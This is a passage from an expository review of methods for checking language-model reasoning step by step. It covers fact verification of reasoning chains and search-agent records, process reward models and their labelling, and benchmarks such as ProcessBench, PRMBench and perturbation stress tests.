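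Question difficulty may explain some of this gap, since a question about an obscure person is likely to produce both more wrong facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared hallucinated and clean chains that answered the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. For each question, they plotted the share of hallucinated chains that reached the right answer against the share of clean chains that did. If wrong facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, which the researchers take as evidence that hallucinated chains reach the right answer less often on the same question.

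The slopes are weaker evidence than they look. A share based on as few as ten chains is imprecise, and imprecise horizontal values flatten a fitted line even when there is no real difference. A real difference would still be only an association, because the researchers didn't insert wrong facts to see whether the answers changed. A model that recalls little about a subject may write a wrong fact and then a wrong answer without the first causing the second. A separate experiment did show that recalled facts can influence the answer. With its reasoning switched off, the model answered better when given the extracted facts than when given meaningless text of similar length.

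Gekhman and colleagues also simulated a system that keeps only chains whose facts are all correct. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But keeping every chain that stated any facts, right or wrong, gave 30.2% and 58.4%, so checking the facts added only 1.1 and 1.4 percentage points. They suggest that developers could also use such checks as rewards in training.

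### When the search settles nothing

The checker in *Thinking to Recall* abstained when the evidence was inconclusive, but it was instructed to call a fact incorrect when it found no evidence at all. Some chains were therefore labeled hallucinated only because the search couldn't confirm a fact. Some of those facts may have been true, since about half of a small sample of unsupported steps in REVEAL turned out to be true. If many were, the real gap between clean and hallucinated chains may be larger than the reported one.

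Chen and colleagues designed ReasonDiag to flag a step when sources are absent or when they conflict. The system shows the flags to a person, who can open each one and read the evidence. The team argues that a false flag takes only a short check to dismiss, while a missed error may force the person to search a long chain with no flag to guide them.

ReasonDiag found more errors than a simpler method that just asked GPT-5 whether each sentence was wrong, but it also raised many more false flags. On the 13 chains, ReasonDiag flagged 80.1% of the wrong sentences, and 30.6% of its flags were right. The simpler method flagged 65.8% of the wrong sentences, and 43.2% of its flags were right. These scores combine factual and logical errors, so they don't show how many of ReasonDiag's false flags come from flagging every unsettled fact. Some probably come from its logic check, which translates each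 inference into formulas and rejects any inference that depends on an unstated assumption.

Abstaining avoids these false flags but leaves the step unjudged. That is acceptable when a system has 100 chains to choose from and can discard some. But a doctor or lawyer who needs to know whether a particular statement is true learns only that the search failed.

A third option is to use a different kind of evidence when the search fails. Su and colleagues built a checker that relies on retrieved passages when they support or contradict an answer, and on the answering model's uncertainty when the passages don't contain enough information. This checker did better than the passage-based checker alone in 10 of the 12 tests. However, it judged short answers rather than steps in a reasoning chain, and uncertainty doesn't help detect a falsehood that the model states confidently.

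### Correcting steps during generation

*SAFE* (unrelated to an earlier Google fact-checker of the same name) corrects a reasoning chain while the model is still writing it. The generator receives a question and ten passages, then proposes one step at a time, each stating a single relation, such as that between a film and its director. A separate verifier, fine-tuned from the small open model Qwen3-8B, either accepts the step or returns the type of error, an explanation and advice on what to do next. The generator can try up to three times to correct a step.

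To train the verifier, Kwon and colleagues used a larger model to write sound chains and then put errors into them. They added examples of mistakes that an early version of the verifier had made, such as confusing similar names, for a total of about 11,500 examples. They also removed the 3% to 14% of questions in each benchmark whose passages didn't seem to support a complete path to the answer. When they put 5,300 examples based on such questions back into the training data, final accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points. They attribute the drop to contradictory labels that taught the verifier to approve unsupported steps.

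The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three benchmarks with 1,000 questions each. The questions require facts from several passages. For the self-check, each generator judged and revised its own steps.

| Generator | No check | Self-check | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8 | 74.9 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 80.7 | 75.1 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.6 | 74.3 | 85.4 |
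| Qwen3 8B | 80.6 | 77.5 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 74.1 | 84.3 |
| Average | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |

Four of the five generators did worse when they checked their own steps, even though they were given the relevant passages. SAFE improved all five. These are small models, and stronger ones gained less. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite improved from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%. Those tests had only 300 questions, so the gains are nine and ten more correct answers.

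The gains in accuracy don't show how many wrong steps the verifier missed or how many sound ones it rejected. Much of the improvement came from its advice. Llama reached 77.9% with explanations of the errors alone, and 85.4% with advice, whether or not explanations were included. A verifier whose advice covers what to look up next does part of the reasoning itself, and it may raise accuracy even when the step it rejected was sound.

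In most of these tests the verifier didn't need to search, because the ten passages contained the evidence. In one experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed a necessary passage and trained the verifier to notice the gap and write a search query. Accuracy averaged 44.9% without the search and 85.8% with it. Only one passage was missing, and the training had prepared the verifier for this kind of gap. Kwon and colleagues don't present the result as a solution to open-ended search.

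### Checking against what an agent has already read

Some models search while they reason, so the record of their work includes the pages they found, and a verifier can check each claim against those pages. Jeon, Yoo and Lee (2026), in *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails*, examined 500 records from the agent Search-R1 on each of three benchmarks. Even among records with the right final answer, the reasoning was flawed in 19.6% on HotpotQA, 43.7% on MuSiQue and 55.1% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Often the agent had made a claim without evidence.

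Their verifier, GraphRail, uses a small language model only to convert text into triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object. "Mozart was born in 1756" becomes (Mozart, born in, 1756), and a question about his birth year becomes (Mozart, born in, ?). A program then looks for triples from the retrieved pages and from the agent's reasoning that match the question. It gives each known part a similarity score and uses the lowest:

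match = min(subject similarity, relation similarity, object similarity)

The program scores a match by its lowest similarity and accepts scores of 0.60 or more. If the three similarities are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the score is 0.40 and the program rejects the match, although the average is 0.75. Using the minimum prevents two good fits from outweighing a bad one. Unknown parts, like the birth year here, don't count towards the score.

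If the pages and the reasoning fill the gap with different values, GraphRail reports a conflict. If the reasoning gives a value and no page does, the claim is unsupported. If neither addresses the question, evidence is missing. Any one of these marks the whole record as flawed. Each claim must be supported by pages the agent found before making it.

Jeon and colleagues emphasise GraphRail's recall, which was the highest in all nine combinations of agent and benchmark. But on HotpotQA it achieved this by flagging nearly every record. How often each verifier flagged an error-free record can be estimated from its published precision and recall and the share of Search-R1's records that were error-free (45.2%), assuming that both sets of figures are based on the same labels.

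| Verifier | Flawed records flagged | Sound records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GraphRail (4B version) | 96% | 84% |
| IBM Granite 8B | 63% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 56% | 14% |

The study's main measure hides this problem. It is F6, a variant of F1 that gives far more weight to recall (R) than to precision (P), the share of flags that are right:

F6 = 37 × P × R ÷ (36 × P + R)

GraphRail scored 94.3 on this measure. A verifier that flagged every record would score 97.8, with 54.8% precision and 100% recall.

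The rule for whole records probably explains many of the false flags, because each additional claim, like each additional step in a chain, adds another chance of a false flag. False flags can also occur when an agent correctly recalls a fact that none of its pages mention, or when a page phrases the fact in a way the program fails to match.

The same diagnoses were more useful as feedback during the search. With GraphRail's comments, Search-R1's exact-match accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA rose from 38.8% to as much as 46.4%. But another agent, ReAct, did worse with the comments on two of the three benchmarks. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the comments got mixed up with the retrieved evidence in ReAct's format.

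For agents that operate a web browser, the record also includes screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to report on the uses and performance of an image-captioning model. The agent opened the abstract of the model's paper, which reports a 2.8% improvement on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, but it wrote "+6.2%" in its final answer. Both figures are plausible, so a verifier without the abstract would be unlikely to catch the error. The correct figure was in one of the agent's screenshots, so checking it did not require a new search.

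Their system, the Universal Verifier, caught the error. It first writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that the agent's behaviour can't influence them. For each criterion it selects the most relevant screenshots, since a single abstract is easy to overlook among dozens of images. It then scores the agent's work twice, once from the agent's text and once with the screenshots. A claim that looks sound in the text but doesn't match the screenshots loses points.

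The study compared the Universal Verifier's verdicts with human verdicts on whole tasks, not on single steps. In one set of 140 tasks and another of 106, the Universal Verifier passed 1% and 8% of the failed tasks, while an older checker from the WebVoyager benchmark, running on GPT-4o, passed 45% and 60%. The Universal Verifier also rejected more of the successful tasks, 32% and 31% against 24% and 12% for the older checker. Part of the difference in how many failed tasks they passed came from the Universal Verifier's newer model, GPT-5.2. When the WebVoyager checker ran on GPT-5.2, it passed 10% and 28% of the failed tasks but rejected 44% and 18% of the successful ones.

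The human verdicts weren't entirely reliable either. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasons, annotators on the second set changed 34 of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, 31 of them from success to failure. Some may have deferred to a detailed explanation, but others found real oversights. One annotator had accepted an agent's list of services at a UPS location because they sounded like normal UPS services, but then rechecked the screenshots and found that none of them showed those services.

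## ProcessBench and PRMBench: verifiers trained on mathematics

A verifier for mathematics has to work out whether each step is correct, because it can't look up a step in a newly written solution as it could a date of birth. Most specialised verifiers are process reward models (PRMs), which are trained on solutions whose steps have been labelled. The source of those labels strongly affects which wrong steps a PRM accepts and which correct ones it rejects.

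### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels such as those in PRM800K are expensive, especially for hard problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, therefore labelled steps automatically, using only the correct final answer to each problem. A language model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the results give a hard or a soft label:

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer, otherwise 0

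soft label = continuations that reach the correct answer ÷ all continuations

Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and trained their PRM on hard labels. The training data were about 440,000 solutions to problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems.

Suppose a pen costs £3, and Ana buys four and pays with a £20 note. How much change does she get? A solution begins "Four pens cost 4 × 3 = £14", which is false. Five of the eight continuations subtract 14 from 20 and answer £6. The other three redo the multiplication, get £12 and give the correct answer, £8. The soft label for the false step is 3/8, or 0.375. The hard label is 1, so a PRM trained on it is trained to score "4 × 3 = 14" as a correct step.

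A false step can easily get such a label. If each of eight continuations has a 3/8 chance of recovering from the mistake, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (5/8)⁸, or about 98%. Even if each has only a one in ten chance, the false step still gets a hard label of 1 about 57% of the time. Sampling more continuations makes the mislabeling more likely, because each one is another chance to recover.

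Correct steps can also get the wrong label. On an olympiad problem, a model might solve the problem from a correct step only one time in ten. All eight continuations from that step would then fail 43% of the time, and the step would get a label of 0.

Wang and colleagues acknowledged that their definition of a good step introduces some noise into the labels, but the PRM trained on them still helped choose among answers. For each of 500 MATH problems, it picked one of 256 solutions written by a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. Its choices were correct 44.5% of the time, compared with 39.4% for a majority vote.

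### Correct steps and recoverable steps

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that sampled labels have a more basic problem than noise. They work on Alibaba's Qwen models and had trained PRMs on such labels with disappointing results. A step's correctness is fixed once the model has written it, but a sampled label estimates the chance of success from there, which also depends on how hard the rest of the problem is and how capable the continuing model is. A stronger model might correct Ana's mistake in all eight continuations, which would raise the soft label for "4 × 3 = 14" to 1.

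A value model predicts future success, which helps in deciding whether to continue a half-finished solution. But finding the wrong line in a finished solution requires judging whether each line is correct.

Some newer methods represent the two ideas separately. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train a PRM to estimate two probabilities for each step. The break probability is the chance that the step puts an error into reasoning that was valid so far, and the repair probability is the chance that it fixes an earlier error. The PRM combines them into a running score:

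chance valid now = chance valid before × (1 − break) + chance invalid before × repair

If the PRM gives Ana's first step a break probability of 0.9, the score falls from 1 to 0.1. If the next step corrects the multiplication, and the PRM gives it a repair probability of 0.8 and a break probability of 0.05, the score rises to about 0.82. The PRM can therefore learn from a correct final answer without treating every earlier step as correct.

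Human labels provide few examples of such repairs, because PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first error. Gan and colleagues combined a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of solutions labelled only by outcome. In beam search, which extends only the highest-scoring partial solutions, their PRM improved final answers by an average of 5.6% over a strong Qwen PRM, but this doesn't show how often the PRM identifies a wrong step.

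### ProcessBench: errors that models made on their own

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench from naturally occurring errors. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models solved problems from GSM8K, MATH and the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The benchmark contains 3,400 of their solutions, about half of them with a correct final answer. A language model redivided the solutions into steps of similar scope, because some models had put a line break after every small calculation and others had written long paragraphs.

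One problem asks for a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly subtracts 360° to get 208°, but then states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and arrives at cos 28°. The correct answer is 152. A verifier that flags the step after the false identity gets no credit.

Three experts checked each solution against the reference solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined, and the team discarded the solution unless three experts gave the same verdict. Annotation removed about 30% of solutions. Among the remaining Omni-MATH solutions, the first three experts all agreed on only 47.8% of those with errors, compared with 80.1% of the error-free ones. Because of this filtering, the benchmark probably contains fewer debatable steps than real solutions do, and Zheng and colleagues caution that some labels on the hardest problems may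 still be wrong.

The table gives balanced F1 scores for whole solutions, from late 2024.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K, 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
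| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The last three are critics. QwQ and o1-mini were early reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, and o1-mini's score fell much less on the olympiad problems than the others' did. The PRMs scored each step without writing out any reasoning. A PRM can recognise a multiplication error in a grade-school solution from the line alone, but checking an olympiad step often requires further reasoning.

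### How the source of the labels changes the mistakes

Zhang and colleagues then compared labels from three sources by training four PRMs from the same 7B model. Two learned from the same 860,000 solutions, one with labels from sampled continuations and the other with labels from a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which judged each step. The third used human labels from PRM800K, and the fourth used the original Math-Shepherd data. The table shows the percentage of flawed solutions in which each PRM found the first error and the percentage of sound solutions it accepted, for the easiest and hardest parts of ProcessBench.

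| Source of labels | GSM8K: errors found | GSM8K: sound passed | Omni-MATH: errors found | Omni-MATH: sound passed | Average F1, all four parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, Math-Shepherd data | 46.4 | 95.9 | 4.0 | 95.0 | 28.9 |
| Sampled, Qwen data | 62.3 | 91.2 | 12.1 | 54.4 | 40.1 |
| Judged by a model | 44.0 | 99.0 | 22.3 | 95.4 | 46.5 |
| Human | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on Qwen's sampled labels had the best F1 of the four on grade-school problems. On Omni-MATH, it found few errors and raised a false alarm on almost half of the correct solutions. This would be expected if many correct steps on hard problems had been labelled wrong because no sampled continuation reached the right answer. But sampled labels don't always produce a harsh verifier, since the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted nearly everything on Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on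 model-judged labels seldom rejected a correct solution but missed most errors.

The human labels gave the best average with the least data, about 264,000 solutions, although they covered only MATH problems. This comparison is less controlled than the one between sampled and model-judged labels, because the solutions also differed. The ranking also depends on the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored only 61.2 on ProcessBench as a critic. A stronger model would probably write better labels.

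Two flawed sources of labels can be more useful together if they make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if sampling and the judge agreed on where the first error was, or that there was none. In Ana's case, the judge would probably reject "4 × 3 = 14" but the hard label marks it correct, so the filter would discard the solution. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the sampled labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

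Hard and soft labels gave similar results on 3 million unfiltered examples, but hard labels did clearly better on the 1.5 million that passed the filter. The researchers suggest that soft labels blur the distinction between correct and wrong steps, because many entirely correct steps get a value below 1. They also tried labeling a step wrong even when some of its continuations succeeded, but the stricter the rule, the worse the PRM became. The PRM did best when a step was labeled wrong only if all eight continuations failed, even though this rule labels Ana's false step correct.

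The team's final PRMs, trained with the filter, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters and 78.3 with 72 billion. The 7B model scored 12 points higher than the 72B judge that had helped label its training data. An error that both sources overlook still enters the training data as a correct step, and a sound step that both reject enters as an error.

### Why good choices can hide poor checking

Before ProcessBench, developers mostly evaluated a PRM by having it choose the best of several answers. On that test, the ranking in the Qwen comparison was almost reversed. With eight candidates per problem across seven benchmarks, the PRM trained on Qwen's sampled labels chose a correct answer 65.9% of the time, compared with 65.3% for the one trained on model-judged labels and 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. A majority vote did better than all three, at 66.2%. The gaps are small, but these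 scores don't reflect the human-label PRM's large lead in finding errors.

The two tests reward different behaviour. Suppose one solution to an olympiad problem reaches the correct answer through an invalid step, and another gets the answer wrong because of a subtle mistake. A PRM that catches only the invalid step will choose the second solution and lose the point, while one that misses both mistakes may choose the first and gain it.

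ProcessBench includes 259 Omni-MATH solutions that reach a correct answer but contain a wrong step. The public Math-Shepherd PRM located the error in 14.7% of them, the one trained on PRM800K in 28.2%, and Qwen's 7B and 72B PRMs, trained on filtered data, in 56.0% and 64.5%. Most PRMs of the time therefore missed the great majority of these errors, which did not lower their scores when the task was to choose a correct answer.

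Some PRMs had in effect become answer checkers. For four of the public PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score in a solution fell more than 40% of the time on the last step, which usually contains the answer. Since the lowest score has the most influence on a solution's total, these PRMs often ranked solutions by how plausible the answer looked.

How a system combines step scores should also depend on what the labels measure. If three steps each have an independent 0.5 chance of being correct, multiplying gives 0.125, the chance that all three are correct. But if each score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the correct answer, and it stays at 0.5 after every step, the final chance is still 0.5, and multiplying would count the same uncertainty three times. In the Qwen experiments, PRMs trained on sampled labels selected responses best when they used only the last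 score, while those trained on human or model-judged labels did better with the product or the minimum.

### PRMBench: errors made to order

PRMBench sorts errors by type, which ProcessBench doesn't do. Song and colleagues made its flawed solutions by asking GPT-4o to rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K with particular kinds of error. The benchmark has 6,216 items and 83,456 step labels. An average item has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. Eight of the nine categories contain errors and have about 750 items each. The ninth has 165 items with different correct solutions to the same problems, to test whether a verifier rejects an unfamiliar but sound approach.

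Five volunteers checked a tenth of the items and judged the change correct and reasonable in just over 92% of them. Up to 8% of the benchmark's items may therefore have questionable labels.

The table shows PRMScores by category for people, a large PRM, a general critic and a newer PRM described below.

| What is wrong | People | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPT-4o | GPRM-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant steps | 80.2 | 50.4 | 57.0 | 69.5 |
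| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 58.8 | 62.4 | 64.8 |
| Statement contradicts known facts | 84.8 | 73.7 | 72.0 | 80.3 |
| Steps contradict each other | 85.0 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 76.1 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 81.3 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 75.4 |
| False statement made with confidence | 86.1 | 78.6 | 71.1 | 82.6 |
| Missing condition or premise | 81.6 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 65.9 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 71.2 | 65.7 | 75.2 |
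| Nothing (alternative solutions) | 96.2 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 74.6 |

The large PRM scored lowest on redundant steps. If the two halves of PRMScore are weighted equally, a verifier that passed every step in that category would score about 46, so the PRM's 50.4 is little better. But redundant steps are not false, as Song and colleagues note, and many PRMs learned to accept them. For example, when Zheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K, they counted steps labeled "neutral" as correct, including valid but unhelpful ones. Part of the low score therefore reflects disagreement about what a verifier should reject.

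Missing conditions are a more serious weakness, because they can invalidate a solution. For example, a solution might divide both sides of an equation by x without ruling out x = 0. Every line looks like ordinary algebra, and the verifier has to detect the missing condition. Even GPRM-14B scored almost 16 points below people in this category.

Some PRMs accepted most steps, whether correct or wrong. ReasonEval-7B was right on 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of wrong ones, and RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B on 95.0% and 13.0%. GPT-4o was more balanced, with 82.9% and 58.2%. A verifier that never flags anything would also get near-perfect scores on alternative solutions, so those scores are weak evidence that a PRM is accurate. The PRMs found late errors more easily than early ones, while the large commercial models did about equally well at every position.

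PRMBench's results on choosing among answers match those of the Qwen study. Seven PRMs had PRMScores from 47.0 to 65.5, but their accuracy when picking from eight answers ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.05. With only seven models, all so close in accuracy, a modest relationship can't be ruled out, but the result does show that a PRM's accuracy at picking answers is a poor measure of how well it checks steps.

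Made-to-order errors have the advantage that the type and place of each mistake are known. They may be unlike natural errors in several ways:

- GPT-4o wrote each mistake deliberately. A model's own mistakes often look right to it, and a verifier trained on similar text may share the misconception.
- Each type of error is about equally common in PRMBench, so an overall score doesn't reflect how often models make each kind.
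- On average the first error comes at about step 8, whereas in ProcessBench many come within the first few steps.
- The surrounding steps come from a correct solution. An altered line may therefore stand out by its style or by its conflict with the steps around it, while a natural mistake usually fits the reasoning that produced it.

*FG-PRM* (Li, Luo and Du, 2024) used injected errors to train six PRMs, each of which detects one type of hallucination, such as a fabricated statement or a conflict with the problem. Together they identified the types more accurately than ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3, both now long outdated, and improved the choice of answers on GSM8K and MATH. The user can also see from the type label what to repair, but the system has to run six detectors to produce it.

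### A PRM that reads ahead

Most PRMs judge a step from the problem and the text up to that point. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also gives the verifier its own verdicts on the earlier steps and the text of the later ones. The verifier then writes an analysis that checks whether the step agrees with earlier steps, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it serves the original problem.

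Later steps help when a model backtracks from a failed approach. Without them, a verifier may mistake the abandoned approach for the first error. In one test, the verifier misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and in 15.7% with them. The method requires no extra work when the solution is already complete, but a system that checks steps during generation must first write a possible ending for each candidate step.

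The 14B version of GPRM scored 75.8 on ProcessBench and 74.6 on PRMBench, among the strongest published results for PRMs in 2026. Its ProcessBench scores hardly varied with difficulty, at 74.7 on GSM8K and 75.3 on Omni-MATH, while the scores of the PRM trained on PRM800K fell from 68.2 to 44.3 between the same two sets. GPRM writes out its reasoning about each step before it gives a verdict, which may explain part of the difference.

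On PRMBench, GPRM-14B beat Qwen's 72B PRM by 6.4 points, but on ProcessBench it was 2.5 points behind. GPRM-14B's training may have suited PRMBench especially well, because the first stage used injected errors and the second used hard examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions. Success with injected errors seems to carry over only partly to natural ones. Neither PRM reached the 87.9 that o1-mini scored on ProcessBench in 2024. General models have improved greatly since then, so ProcessBench is probably too easy to separate today's best critics, though it remains informative for small PRMs.

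### Training without human labels

Small PRMs take little compute to run but still need labels, and three recent methods obtain them without human annotators. Only some of these methods need the correct final answers.

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, do need them, but avoid sampling continuations for every step. They measure how far a step changes the probability that a language model assigns to the correct answer, compared with several wrong ones:

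score = rise in log probability of the correct answer − average rise for the wrong answers

If a step doubles the probability of the correct answer and halves that of each wrong one, its score is ln 2 + ln 2, or about 1.39. Labelling steps this way took 84% less time than sampling eight continuations per step. A PRM trained on these labels scored 34.6 on ProcessBench and 58.8 on PRMBench, compared with 27.7 and 38.8 for one trained on sampled labels.

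Like a sampled label, this score measures progress towards the answer. In the face-mask problem, the false step with "2 days in a day" could make the correct answer more likely and so earn a high score. A sound opening step that only introduces notation may barely change the probabilities. Lee and colleagues found that their scores were noisy for early steps. Their second version used sampled labels for the first step and reached 36.8 on ProcessBench.

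Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use neither step labels nor correct answers. Their method, uPRM, starts from a language model's own sense of whether "+" or "−" should follow each step. Suppose the model gives "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 after the three steps of a solution. The possible positions of the first error then have these scores:

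- step 1: 0.1
- step 2: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- step 3: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.054
- no error: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216

Step 2 is the most plausible. uPRM does this for about 13 solutions at once, using those already marked as examples for the next, and trains a PRM to prefer positions with high joint scores. On its own, this method can reward a useless pattern, such as marking every solution as correct, because the examples then all agree. uPRM therefore penalizes batches in which too many solutions get the same extreme verdict.

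uPRM scored about 48 on average across the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with about 37 for the same base model when it judged solutions one at a time. uPRM was still unreliable on hard problems, finding the first error in 34% of flawed Omni-MATH solutions and accepting only 48% of sound ones.

Gadetsky and colleagues argue that a PRM can be useful without locating errors precisely, and report that uPRM chose among eight answers about as well as supervised PRMs did. But every PRM scored between 60.0% and 60.8% on that test, including one that scored 26.6 on ProcessBench and one that scored 73.5. The result shows that uPRM is adequate for choosing among answers in this test, where the quality of step checking made almost no difference.

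*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) uses Qwen3-32B to check each solution 16 times and labels each step with the majority verdict. A 14B PRM trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 for one trained on labels from a single check.

Giving the checking model the correct answer lowered its score by 1.1 points, to 66.4. The researchers explain that the checker then tends to accept flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and reject sound ones when it is wrong. Sampled labels also confuse the correctness of steps with that of outcomes. The drop is too small to show that providing the answer does harm, but the result suggests that a capable checker gains little from it.

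| Method | Correct answers needed | Size of PRM | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled labels, as tested by Lee and colleagues | Yes | 4B | 27.7 |
| Contrastive mutual information | Yes | 4B | 34.6 |
| uPRM | No | 14B | 48 |
| ScalePRM | No | 14B | 67.5 |

The PRMs started from different models and used different training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the labelling method. ScalePRM also used a checker more capable than the model it trained. With a 14B checker from the same generation as the PRM, the score was 65.1, so the stronger checker accounts for only a small part of ScalePRM's lead over uPRM.

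Majority voting removes mistakes that vary from one check to the next, but not those the checker makes every time. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps and agreed with single checks on 76% of them and with the majority on 89%. If each check had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, a majority vote of 16 checks would be right about 99% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the researchers' own labels, but much of it probably comes from steps the checker repeatedly gets wrong. A PRM trained on the majority verdicts learns those mistakes too.

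## Stress tests: sound reasoning in an unfamiliar form

Most of the solutions that PRMs learn from share a form, with short steps in a conventional order and no backtracking. A PRM could score such solutions accurately by checking the mathematics, or partly by recognising the usual form of a good solution. A benchmark whose solutions have the same form can't distinguish these two explanations. Lightman and colleagues took their PRM's success on newly released exam questions as a sign that it tolerates a modest change of material. But only the questions were new, and the same generator presumably wrote the solutions, one step per line. A better test changes the form of a solution while keeping its reasoning intact.

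### The same answer in a different form

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) altered solutions in three ways meant to preserve their correctness. An original solution might calculate a = 2 × 3 = 6, then b = 5 − 1 = 4, then a + b = 10.

- Restating adds steps that repeat what the solution has already established, such as a reminder that a now has a value.
- Reordering moves steps that don't depend on each other, for instance by calculating b before a.
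- Confidence phrases, such as "Clearly" or "By definition", go in front of each step.

Llama-3-70B wrote five solutions to each of 1,000 problems from MATH, GSM8K and PRMBench. It then inserted an error near the middle of half of the solutions and continued to a wrong answer. The team removed unusable solutions, leaving 4,687. Five PRMs and Llama-3-8B, a small general model prompted as a critic, scored each solution before and after the changes. A solution's score was the average of its step scores.

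The table shows the correlation between a solution's score and whether its final answer is right, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The last two columns give the percentage of solutions whose score rose by more than a tenth.

| Verifier | Correlation before | After restating | After reordering | Raised by restating | Raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 22.4 | 32.8 |
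| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 7B | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 47.6 | 21.5 |
| Skywork PRM 8B | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 11.8 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek PRM 7B | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 38.8 | 15.1 |
| RLHFlow PRM 8B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – | – |

Reordering was the most damaging change for Math-Shepherd and Skywork, while restating was the most damaging for Qwen and DeepSeek. RLHFlow's scores hardly changed, but they were only weakly related to correctness to begin with. Confidence phrases had the least effect, lowering the correlation by at most 0.02. The critic looks robust, but it could output only 1 or 0, so small changes wouldn't show. Length alone doesn't explain the results, since neutral filler lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by only 0.01, compared with 0.13 for restating.

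Some of the effect of restating comes from averaging. If a solution has k steps and the change adds m more, then

change in score = m ÷ (k + m) × (average score of added steps − average score of original steps)

Restatements are easy to get right, so adding them can raise the average step score of a weak solution. For example, adding two restatements that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the average to 0.7. If the solution's score is instead the product or the minimum of its step scores, an added step can't raise it unless it also changes the scores of neighbouring steps.

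The share of raised scores can also mislead, because it ignores scores that fell. Restating raised more than a fifth of Math-Shepherd's scores by over a tenth, yet its average score fell slightly. Restating mostly moved scores in both directions, which is still harmful when a system uses them to rank solutions.

### Whether the changes were harmless

Three annotators checked 500 altered solutions without knowing the scores. They judged the reasoning still sound in 98.9% of solutions with added confidence phrases, 96.4% of those with restatements and 88.7% of those with reordered steps. The program that reordered steps tracked which step defines each variable, but evidently missed other dependencies. If reordering puts a step before its own justification, a PRM is right to give that step a lower score.

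Shihab and colleagues removed the unsound cases that the annotators found, but the annotators saw only a small sample, so many others probably remain. The remaining cases could explain part of the drop in correlation, because a reordered solution keeps its "correct" label as long as its answer is right. They don't explain well why many scores rose.

The other two changes aren't entirely neutral either. "By definition, b = 5 − 1 = 4" is literally false, since the result comes from arithmetic. The phrase "without loss of generality" makes a mathematical claim that may not hold. In a flawed solution, restating a wrong result adds another wrong step. PRMBench also treats redundant steps as errors, so a verifier built to its standard should lower the score when a solution restates a result.

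*Reward Under Attack* reports that rewording a correct solution barely changes the score it gets from leading PRMs, but that these models often miss deliberately corrupted reasoning.

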